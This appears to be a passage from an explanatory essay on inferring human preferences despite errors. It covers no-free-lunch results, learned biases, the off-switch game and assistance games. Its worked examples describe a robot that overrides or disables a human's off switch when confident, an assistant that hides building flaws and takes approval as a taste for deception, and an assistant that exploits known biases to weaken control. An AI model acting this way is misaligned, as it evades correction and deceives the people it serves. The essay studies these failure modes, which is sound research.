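| −10 for A, −7 for B, −4 for C, −1 for D | Takes the worst meal, or B when distracted | D |

Most onlookers would give the explanation in the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three pairs degenerate. In the second row, the person is a perfect chooser who really did want B on the day the friend was there. In the third, they are a perfect minimiser, who always eats the meal they most dislike. In the fourth, they want nothing and follow a fixed rule. The bottom row reverses the signs in the top row, so the person hates A but is so bad at getting what they want that they nearly always eat it.

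All five pairs predict every lunch correctly. Any other utility function can also fit the behaviour, because the observer can always pair it with a planner that ignores utilities and returns the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no utility function. Changing the menu wouldn't help, since each pair also correctly predicts what the person would choose from any other menu.

An assistant can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If utilities range from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss on one lunch is 2. An assistant that always serves A could lose the full 2. One that serves a random meal could lose 1.5 on average, because it would miss the only good meal three times in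 four, and no other policy has a better worst case with four meals.

### The return of constant utility

Assuming random tie-breaking excluded constant utility because it fixed the planner. Under that planner, an indifferent person chooses A at all ten lunches with a probability of only 1/1,048,576. If the person's planner is instead "take A, whatever the utilities are", the probability is 1, and the ten choices are no evidence against constant utility.

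An observer who is unsure about the planner has to average over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{actions} \mid U) = \sum_p P(p)\, P(\text{actions} \mid U, p)$$

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the person chooses optimally and breaks ties at random. The other 10 per cent is divided equally among four planners, each of which always takes a particular meal, regardless of utility. For ten lunches of A, a utility function that puts A alone on top has a likelihood of 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925. Constant utility has a likelihood of just over 0.025, nearly all of it from the planner that always takes A. The likelihood ratio in favour of a preference for A is about 37 to 1, instead of a million to one, and more lunches of A cannot raise it above that. If the observer had given the four planners half the probability, the ratio would be about 5 to 1.

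The result depends on how the observer spreads probability over the fixed rules. If the observer divided the 10 per cent equally among all 1,048,576 possible ten-day schedules, constant utility would again have a likelihood of 1/1,048,576, because random tie-breaking also makes every schedule equally likely for someone who is indifferent. But most people would think "always A" more plausible than "A, C, C, B, D, A, B, D, D, C", because it is simpler. Here, a preference for simple explanations makes constant utility more credible.

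### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, could identify the right planner and reward. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. If an observer halves the prior probability for every extra bit, a planner-reward pair of complexity $K$ gets a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$.

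Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the person's behaviour. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy. One more short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the perfect chooser, it is "give 1 to what this policy does and 0 to everything else". For constant utility, it is "ignore the utilities and follow this policy". So for every compatible pair $(p,R)$,

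$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. It doesn't depend on the person. If the simplest description of someone's wants and errors takes a million bits, the degenerate pairs take at most a million plus $c$. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward is also a short instruction, and applying it twice restores the original pair, so the two differ in complexity by at most $c$ as well.

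The argument gets weaker as $c$ gets larger. If $c$ is 10 bits, the simplest pair can be at most 1,024 times as probable as a degenerate one. If $c$ is 100 bits, it can be about $10^{30}$ times as probable, which would be enough to dismiss the degenerate pair in practice. Further observations can't change these odds, because all the pairs fit the behaviour perfectly.

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair. Occam's razor would then select that pair, but only because the designer had already put the answer in. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short. They admit that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. In ordinary programming languages, finding a maximum, changing a sign or ignoring an input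 takes a few lines at most.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising only complicated rewards favours constant utility, and penalising only complicated planners favours the perfect chooser. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both explanations, but the observer could still combine them, for example by treating the person as a perfect chooser on some days and as indifferent and following rules on the others. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude constant utility, since following a rule takes no longer than following it and also having wants.

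This shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair, but not that the right pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. A pair that people would accept as reasonable has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to contain many such details, whereas a perfect chooser never makes mistakes. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating wants from errors.

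### How much the theorem shows

Referees for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, raised several of these points about an earlier draft. One objected that the constant might be very large and that the paper hadn't justified its assumption about the complexity of the right pair. This referee found the authors' reply on the second point convincing and raised the score, but still thought the no-free-lunch part added little to the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without human data.

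The conjecture also has a gap, because the right pair's complexity doesn't matter if the person's behaviour is just as complicated. Suppose someone's lunches depend on the price, the weather, how hungry they are and who is with them. The shortest program that reproduces all these choices might store a few tastes and weaknesses and calculate each choice from them. A planner with fixed rules would then have to contain the same tastes and weaknesses, plus an instruction to ignore the official utility function. That would make it slightly longer, so Occam's razor would favour the right pair.

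But it would do so by only a few bits. If reversing the signs takes three more bits, the observer should think the person is 8 times as likely to like A as to hate it and be hopeless at avoiding it, and observing more lunches wouldn't increase those odds. There may also be several sensible ways to divide the same behaviour into wants and errors. If eight of them were equally good, choosing one would take three bits of information that the behaviour doesn't provide.

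The same reasoning would seem to prevent physicists from distinguishing the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, since "It is a law that exactly this history happens" also fits every observation. Someone who only wants to predict events, or what a person will have for lunch, can use any division that predicts correctly. But an assistant needs the right division between utility and errors, because it is supposed to pursue what the person wants and compensate for their mistakes.

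The theorem is best read as showing that data can't replace assumptions about errors. It doesn't establish how strong those assumptions must be, and fairly modest ones may let data determine the rest. For instance, Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 result that observing experts who plan over different periods can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. The theorem also doesn't cover the kinds of simplicity that machine-learning methods use. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier version of the argument, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but thinks it suggests that other methods would fail too.

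### Deciding what counts as an error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions to choose between pairs of utility and errors that predict the same behaviour. Optimal choice and noisy choice are strong assumptions of this kind. People seem to manage with weaker ones, since they allow for one another's mistakes every day and often agree about them.

Regret is an obvious candidate for evidence that a choice was a mistake. Suppose the person looks at the tenth lunch and says they meant to take A. Speaking is behaviour too, so the remark doesn't prove that B was a mistake. A perfect chooser might have wanted B and also wanted to say those words. The remark becomes evidence about wants only if the observer assumes that people who express regret are usually right about what they wanted. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on regret, treats this assumption as an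 extra step after Bayes' rule. Both explanations predict the remark, so the remark alone leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the observer assumes that such remarks are accurate 19 times in 20, even odds become 19 to 1 in favour of a mistake.

The essay also maintains that these assumptions are part of what defines a true reward function, not a means of discovering it. Someone who thinks the diner really prefers A, whatever anybody assumes, would reject that and treat regret as fallible evidence of the preference. The calculation is the same on either view. A sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, asks why the observer should use only regret and not other things that people say about themselves.

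Other people's opinions are another source of information. According to *Humans interpreting humans*, nearly everyone agrees that a person who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. The essay attributes this agreement to people using much the same mental machinery to judge others as they use to judge themselves. An observer could therefore treat human judgements about a person's wants and mistakes as evidence, and ask other diners whether someone deep in conversation meant to pick up B. Researchers already rely on such judgements when they adjust a model until its simulated people behave recognisably like humans.

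These judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. An observer who relied on human judgement would have to decide whose judgement to use and when to ask for it.

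Knowing how a person's mind works might help to settle such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his is better. These two explanations give her opposite rewards for the same action. If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she judged Bob's hand from his confident manner and called because she expected to lose, we would conclude that she wanted to flatter him. This requires knowing what each part of her reasoning stands for, which is much harder to tell from a brain than from a labelled computer program.

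Even a complete description of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to infer its utility. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, after which it presses another. The switch might have forced the agent away from what it wanted, freed it to do what it wanted, or changed what it enjoyed. The agent's whole program is the rule about which button to press, and that rule gives no reason to prefer any of the three interpretations.

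### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions an observer needs. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. The observer saw policies from 8,000 grids. A neural network served as the planner, producing a policy from a map and a set of rewards. Every version of the method assumed that a person plans the same way on every grid.

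Shah and colleagues combined this with one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the rewards on 7,000 of the grids and trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour there. The observer then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour on the other 1,000. In the other, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. The observer first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the person's behaviour.

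Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of people. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each kind had a consistent and a noisy version. To score an inference, they calculated the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the highest possible true reward that policy earned.

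| What the observer assumed | Consistent people | Noisy people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same planner everywhere, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Same planner everywhere, close to optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Same planner everywhere, nothing more | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Noisy choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Optimal choice, with an exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

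When the only assumption was a common planner, the inferred rewards were almost useless. In a podcast interview with Filan, Shah said that a random reward function would earn about zero on these grids. Shah added that neural networks tend towards simple functions, so the result is some evidence that practical forms of simplicity don't avoid the problem either.

That same version was the best at predicting behaviour, so an observer who selected a method by its predictions would have chosen the one that had learned nothing useful about the agent's rewards. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started close to optimal. Both figures are low partly because the agent often had several equally good moves.

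Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either optimal or noisy choice. Knowing some of the rewards improved the average by three points over assuming near-optimality, much less than Shah had expected.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the inaccuracy of the neural planner outweighed the benefit of learning biases. When the person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, against about 87 per cent for the neural planner. But this comparison favours the exact planner most, because its assumption of optimal choice was true. The exact planner also did well with consistent but biased people, probably because most of them still reached the best square. It did badly with noisy people, and its overall average was below that of both learning methods. The results don't include an exact planner that assumed noisy choice, which might have done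 better than all of these methods.

Another reason for caution is that the test mostly required finding the best square, as Shah told Filan. The assumption that the person was close to optimal affected only the network's starting point, so its strength depended on details such as how long the training lasted. All the people were also simulated, and Shah and colleagues accept that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

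In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person and always did at least as well as the earlier method with known rewards.

They also tried it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with rewards. In some tests, the demonstrator consistently reached for a point away from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image. The method still inferred nearly the right rewards. Training with known rewards can therefore handle someone who reliably does the opposite of what they want, a possibility that can't be ruled out by observing behaviour or preferring simpler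 explanations. In another test, the demonstrator only gestured towards where an object should go. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82 per cent of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this approach extracts all the information that the behaviour contains. The proof requires the person to make the same kinds of errors in training and in use. It also requires someone to know the true rewards, which is easy in a simulator but hard with people.

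Filan suggested one way to find tasks where the observer knows what people want. Experimenters sometimes pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anybody who wants the prize and maximises expected utility. In the canteen, the observer could ask the person to fetch C for a friend and see how often they come back with something else. This would reveal slips such as picking up the wrong tray, but not the effects of habit or temptation on what people choose for themselves, so the observer would still have to assume that the errors carry over from one task to the other.

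### Seeking policies the person would approve of

Abram Demski has proposed avoiding part of the problem by not inferring a utility function at all. Under this proposal, called policy alignment, the assistant takes the action that the person would expect to turn out best:

$$\max_a \sum_s P_H(s \mid \text{the assistant takes } a)\; U_H(s)$$

Here $s$ is a way the world might turn out, and $P_H$ and $U_H$ are the person's own beliefs and utilities. The more common approach combines the person's utilities with the assistant's beliefs.

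In the earlier example, the person who takes B, worth 7, may either value a good A at 10 but expect the cook to burn it four times in ten, or value it at 6 and trust the cook not to burn it. If the assistant knows that the cook burns A one time in ten and uses that belief, it has to find out which description is right, because A is worth 9 on the first and 5.4 on the second, compared with 7 for B. Under policy alignment, it serves B in both cases, because the person would expect A to be worth 6 either way. Even for a perfectly rational person, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to all the same decisions, and policy alignment requires only their combined effect.

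The drawback is that the person may miss a meal they would have enjoyed. If they value a good A at 10, they lose 2 units of utility on average when served B, because of a mistaken belief about the cook. They could avoid this by approving a broader policy, such as "order whatever your kitchen records suggest I would like best". Someone who trusted the assistant's records would approve that policy, and someone who didn't would keep getting B. An assistant that acts on its own beliefs doesn't give the person this choice, which is a disadvantage if those beliefs are wrong.

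Policy alignment also differs from copying, because the assistant may do things that the person would never have thought of, as long as the person would expect good results. However, a person may be unable to judge a policy that responds to more information than they could ever read, and it isn't clear what their approval would mean then.

Demski's formula sets irrationality aside by treating the person as having consistent beliefs and utilities. But approving of a policy is also behaviour, and real people can do it by mistake, just as they can pick up B by mistake. A record of approvals fits a planner that says yes to everything as well as it fits a person who sincerely likes the policies, so an assistant that relies on approval still needs an assumption about when people mean it.

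## What the assumption means for an assistant that acts on its inference

An assistant that asks before acting gives the person a chance to catch its mistakes. Whether this helps depends on how well the person would answer, so the behavioural model affects what the assistant does as well as what it learns.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has a plan and a person who can switch it off. The person knows the plan's utility $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. It can bypass the switch and carry out the plan (yielding $U$), switch itself off (yielding 0), or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

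Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. An optimal person would allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for an optimal person is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the plan might be either good or bad. The advantage over the next best option is

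$$\min\Big\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Big\}$$

The first term is the assistant's gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting at once. Here they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the advantage is 0.1. Random tie-breaking doesn't affect this result, because a plan worth exactly 0 yields 0 whether or not the person allows it.

The robot benefits from the switch only because the person's decision depends on $U$. If the switch instead tripped at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.4, and the robot would do better to bypass it.

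### Waiting for someone who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9(1-e) - 0.1e = 0.9 - e$$

This is more than 0.8 only if $e$ is below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is better if the person errs less often than the robot's best guess would. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of its plan would override anyone who erred more than one time in a hundred. If it were certain, it would have a reason to override anyone who might err at all.

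An assistant is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that is wrongly certain would reason the same way about a competent adult.

The robot can also be wrong about $e$. If it believes the person never errs, but they err 30 per cent of the time, it waits and gets 0.6 when it could have had 0.8. If it believes they err 20 per cent of the time, but they err only 2 per cent of the time, it acts and gets 0.8 when it could have had 0.88. The second loss is smaller on average, but because the robot acts without waiting, nobody can stop the plan in the one case in ten where it is bad.

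A designer might try to prevent this by making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants. If it thought the plan had only a 60 per cent chance of being good, it would wait for anyone who erred less than 40 per cent of the time. Waiting for the person who errs 30 per cent of the time again lowers the expected payoff by 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such excess uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that this loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

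The noisy-choice model predicts that people make fewer errors when more is at stake. For a plan worth +1 or −1, waiting is better than acting if $\beta$ is above 2.2. For a plan worth +10 or −10, $\beta$ only has to be above 0.22. The prediction may be wrong for someone who has misunderstood what the plan would do.

Another assumption of the game is that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. If the robot could disable the switch, investigate for itself and be wrong only 5 per cent of the time, that would be worth 0.85, compared with 0.82 for waiting for someone who errs 8 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the robot an incentive to disable the switch.

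### Learning from choices before asking

In the off-switch game, the robot's probabilities are given as part of the set-up. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead derive them from the person's choices. The person first sends the assistant a record of comparisons, such as "this risotto is better than that one". The assistant uses this record to estimate the person's utility function, then compares a new option with the status quo. It can adopt the new option, do nothing or let the person decide.

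An earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), left out this learning stage. Benavoli and colleagues also object that it treats an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility. In their model, the person wants the better option but misjudges each one by a random amount.

The table applies their formula to a new option with an expected utility of 1 and a status quo worth 0. The assistant's uncertainty is the standard deviation of its estimate. The noisy person's error in judging the difference between the options has a standard deviation of 1. Adopting the new option immediately is worth 1 in every row.

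| Assistant's uncertainty | Letting an optimal person decide | Letting the noisy person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.32 |

An assistant that is certain of a person's utility gains nothing by deferring to them if they choose optimally, and does worse by deferring if they make mistakes. An uncertain assistant should always defer to a person who chooses optimally, but should defer to one who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain enough.

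Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never let the person decide. Assistants that also estimated their own uncertainty sometimes let the person decide, even with fairly crude approximations.

If asking has any drawback, an assistant that is already certain no other option is better won't ask, even if the person chooses optimally. In the canteen, an observer who assumes optimal choice is certain after one lunch of A that no other meal is better. An assistant with this belief would trust the person's answer completely but see no point in asking for it. If the person took A only out of habit, the assistant would have become certain too soon.

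### Choosing between options that don't compare

A person may seem to make mistakes because the observer insists on an answer. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone who has several utility functions and no fixed way of trading them off.

Suppose A scores 10 for taste and 2 for health, while C scores 4 for taste and 8 for health. The person puts some weight on taste and the rest on health, and prefers A whenever the weight on taste is above one half. If this weight varies daily with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, they choose A on 69 per cent of days and C on the other 31 per cent. An assistant that takes the average weights to be the person's true utility function will conclude that they make a mistake whenever they choose C. If it is also certain of that function,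 it will order A without asking.

The person isn't making mistakes, and would never choose a meal that was worse for both taste and health. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences for training language models by requiring people to pick one of two answers. They recommend letting people say that neither option is better, so that the assistant can learn several utility functions. They then prove that no other action is better than letting a rational person decide.

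This is weaker than the result for a single utility function. Asking about A and C is neither better nor worse than ordering A, because neither meal beats the other on both counts. Benavoli and colleagues say that an assistant in this position remains undecided and takes no action.

Another proposal is to give an instruction to shut down strict priority, so that no amount of other utility can outweigh it. (This is what "non-Archimedean" refers to.) The assistant's inferences about lunch would then not affect whether it obeys. The proposal still assumes that people make no mistakes about shutdown, on the grounds that the instruction is simple enough to understand. That is more plausible than assuming they make no mistakes about anything, although the toddler in the car would be an exception.

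### Approval of a house with hidden flaws

An assistant that expects optimal behaviour can also draw the wrong conclusion from a person's approval. Suppose it builds houses, and four in five are sound. It can leave any flaws visible or hide them. The person then approves the house or has it torn down. Approving a sound house is worth 10, and tearing a house down is worth 0.

The assistant is unsure how the person feels about deception. If the person minds it, approving a house with hidden flaws is worth −100 to them. If they enjoy it, approving any house built this way is worth 11 to them.

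| What the assistant does | Value if the person minds | Value if the person enjoys it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves flaws visible | 8 | 8 |
| Hides flaws from someone who always responds optimally | 8 | 11 |
| Hides flaws from someone who can't see them | −12 | 11 |

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows, and the assistant plans as if the person will act optimally. An assistant that builds houses therefore expects a person who minds flaws to tear down every flawed house, however well it has hidden the flaws. Hiding them then seems to do no harm and might please the person, so the assistant hides them.

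Real people can't see hidden flaws, so they approve the house. The assistant knows that the house is flawed and takes their approval as proof that they enjoy deception. Allowing for noise in their choices doesn't fix this. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, someone who minds being deceived would approve a flawed house about once in 22,000 times, so a single approval still favours the conclusion that they enjoy deception by about 16,500 to 1.

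If the assistant's model included the fact that the person can't see the flaws, both kinds of person would be equally likely to approve, and the assistant would learn nothing from their approval. It would then hide flaws only if it was already more than 87 per cent sure that the person enjoyed deception. But the assistant has to use this fact when it infers what the person wants, because it might predict that people will approve flawed houses and still go wrong if it interprets their approval as optimal play.

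The same assumption can make an assistant withhold help. Suppose someone wants to solve a puzzle but needs a hint. If they give up, an assistant that assumes they could have solved it alone will infer that they didn't want to solve it. If giving a hint has any downside, the assistant will never give one.

The assumption can also lead the assistant to avoid evidence that would correct its inference. For example, a diner might choose B from a menu of B and C, but choose C most often when A is also available. The assistant thinks that either B or C is the favourite, and offering a third meal costs a little extra. It therefore offers only B and C, sees the diner take B and concludes that B is the favourite. It has no reason to offer all three meals, even though the diner's choices from that menu would have raised doubts.

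### A cook who knows the robot is learning

Some researchers have built assistants on more realistic models of people. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses a model from cognitive science in which a person chooses noisily but anticipates how the robot will interpret each action. The robot's inference takes this into account, as in the earlier game with blocks.

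They tested this in a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the person wants soup and the robot initially expects salad. The person waits for a turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the robot correctly infers soup. A robot using standard IRL fails here because it assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe.

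The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| How the simulated person chooses | Standard IRL | Robot and person who anticipate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily, $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| Noisily, $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| Noisily, $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Optimally | 71% | 100% |

Standard IRL did worse with a person who made no mistakes than the new method did with a noisy one at a $\beta$ of 5. In this kitchen, the robot's understanding of what the person was trying to do mattered more than whether the person chose perfectly.

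The people were all simulated, and they behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted. Fisac and colleagues cite evidence that people teach one another in this way, but that doesn't show that they would teach a kitchen robot the same way. They also note that several conventions can work equally well. Pressing a blue button, for example, could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and the method fails if the partners settle on different meanings.

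### Advice that allows for biases

Fisac and colleagues assume in advance what kind of error the person makes. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that instead infers both the person's biases and what the person wants while helping with a new task. It mainly gives advice, and the person makes the decisions.

In this model, the person first picks an action noisily, based on their own, possibly biased view of the problem. They then compare it with the assistant's suggestion and decide, again noisily, whether to switch. If someone in the canteen has picked B, worth 7, and $\beta$ for this second decision is 1, they would accept a suggestion of A, worth 10, about 95 per cent of the time, and a suggestion of D, worth 1, about once in 400 times. Bad advice therefore does little harm, as long as the person can recognise it.

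In one test, simulated people planned a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of them had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, from the 18th interaction onwards, people with this assistant had significantly better trips than those with any of the alternatives. One alternative was an assistant that watched the person for a while, inferred their wants and biases, and then took over.

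In the other test, simulated people managed stocks of three products and consistently overestimated or underestimated demand. Over 20 runs, they earned an average of 123.7 without help, 165.6 when an assistant watched and then took over, and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that knew the true rewards and made all the decisions earned 187.6. In both tests, assistants that assumed a particular bias, or none, did significantly worse than the one that inferred the bias.

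The assistant already knew what form the biases could take and had to infer only whether they were present or how strong they were. De Peuter and Kaski did not test the assistant with real people, or with a model of the person that had the wrong form. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control. For example, it could use its knowledge of which flaws people overlook to decide which ones to hide.

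### Building houses with real players

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, went further by testing an assistant with real people in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The player can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't and has to infer the design from what the player does. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. The assistant learns to predict both the design and the player's next move, and uses these predictions to plan ahead.

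Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players for training the assistant. Two chose nearly optimally, one of them approximating noisy choice. Three imitated recordings of five real players. The other three combined imitation with planning, favouring moves that were both useful and typical of people. The table shows how much of a house each kind finished when building alone. For the imitation and combined kinds, it uses the models trained on all the recordings.

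| Player | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal models | 96–97% | 99–100% |
| Imitation | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation and planning | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | 42% | 80% |

The near-optimal players built far too fast and were by far the worst at predicting real players' moves. The imitation models predicted individual moves best, but their small errors accumulated and they built the houses too slowly. *AssistanceZero* reports that, when paired with the full range of simulated players, assistants trained with the near-optimal players did worst and those trained with the combined models did best.

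Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combined model to train their final assistant. In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179.

Sixteen people then each built one house several times: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They weren't told which helper they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built something wrong, a player could break one or two of the wrong blocks and it would remove others.

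This is good evidence that the assistant helps real people, but weaker evidence about the assumption of optimal choice. None of the sixteen players worked with an assistant trained on a near-optimal player, so that comparison comes only from simulations. The blueprint also told the players what to build, so they could only make mistakes in how they built it, such as misplacing a block or working in an inefficient order. The study therefore didn't test whether the assistant could distinguish what someone wants from a habit or a temptation.
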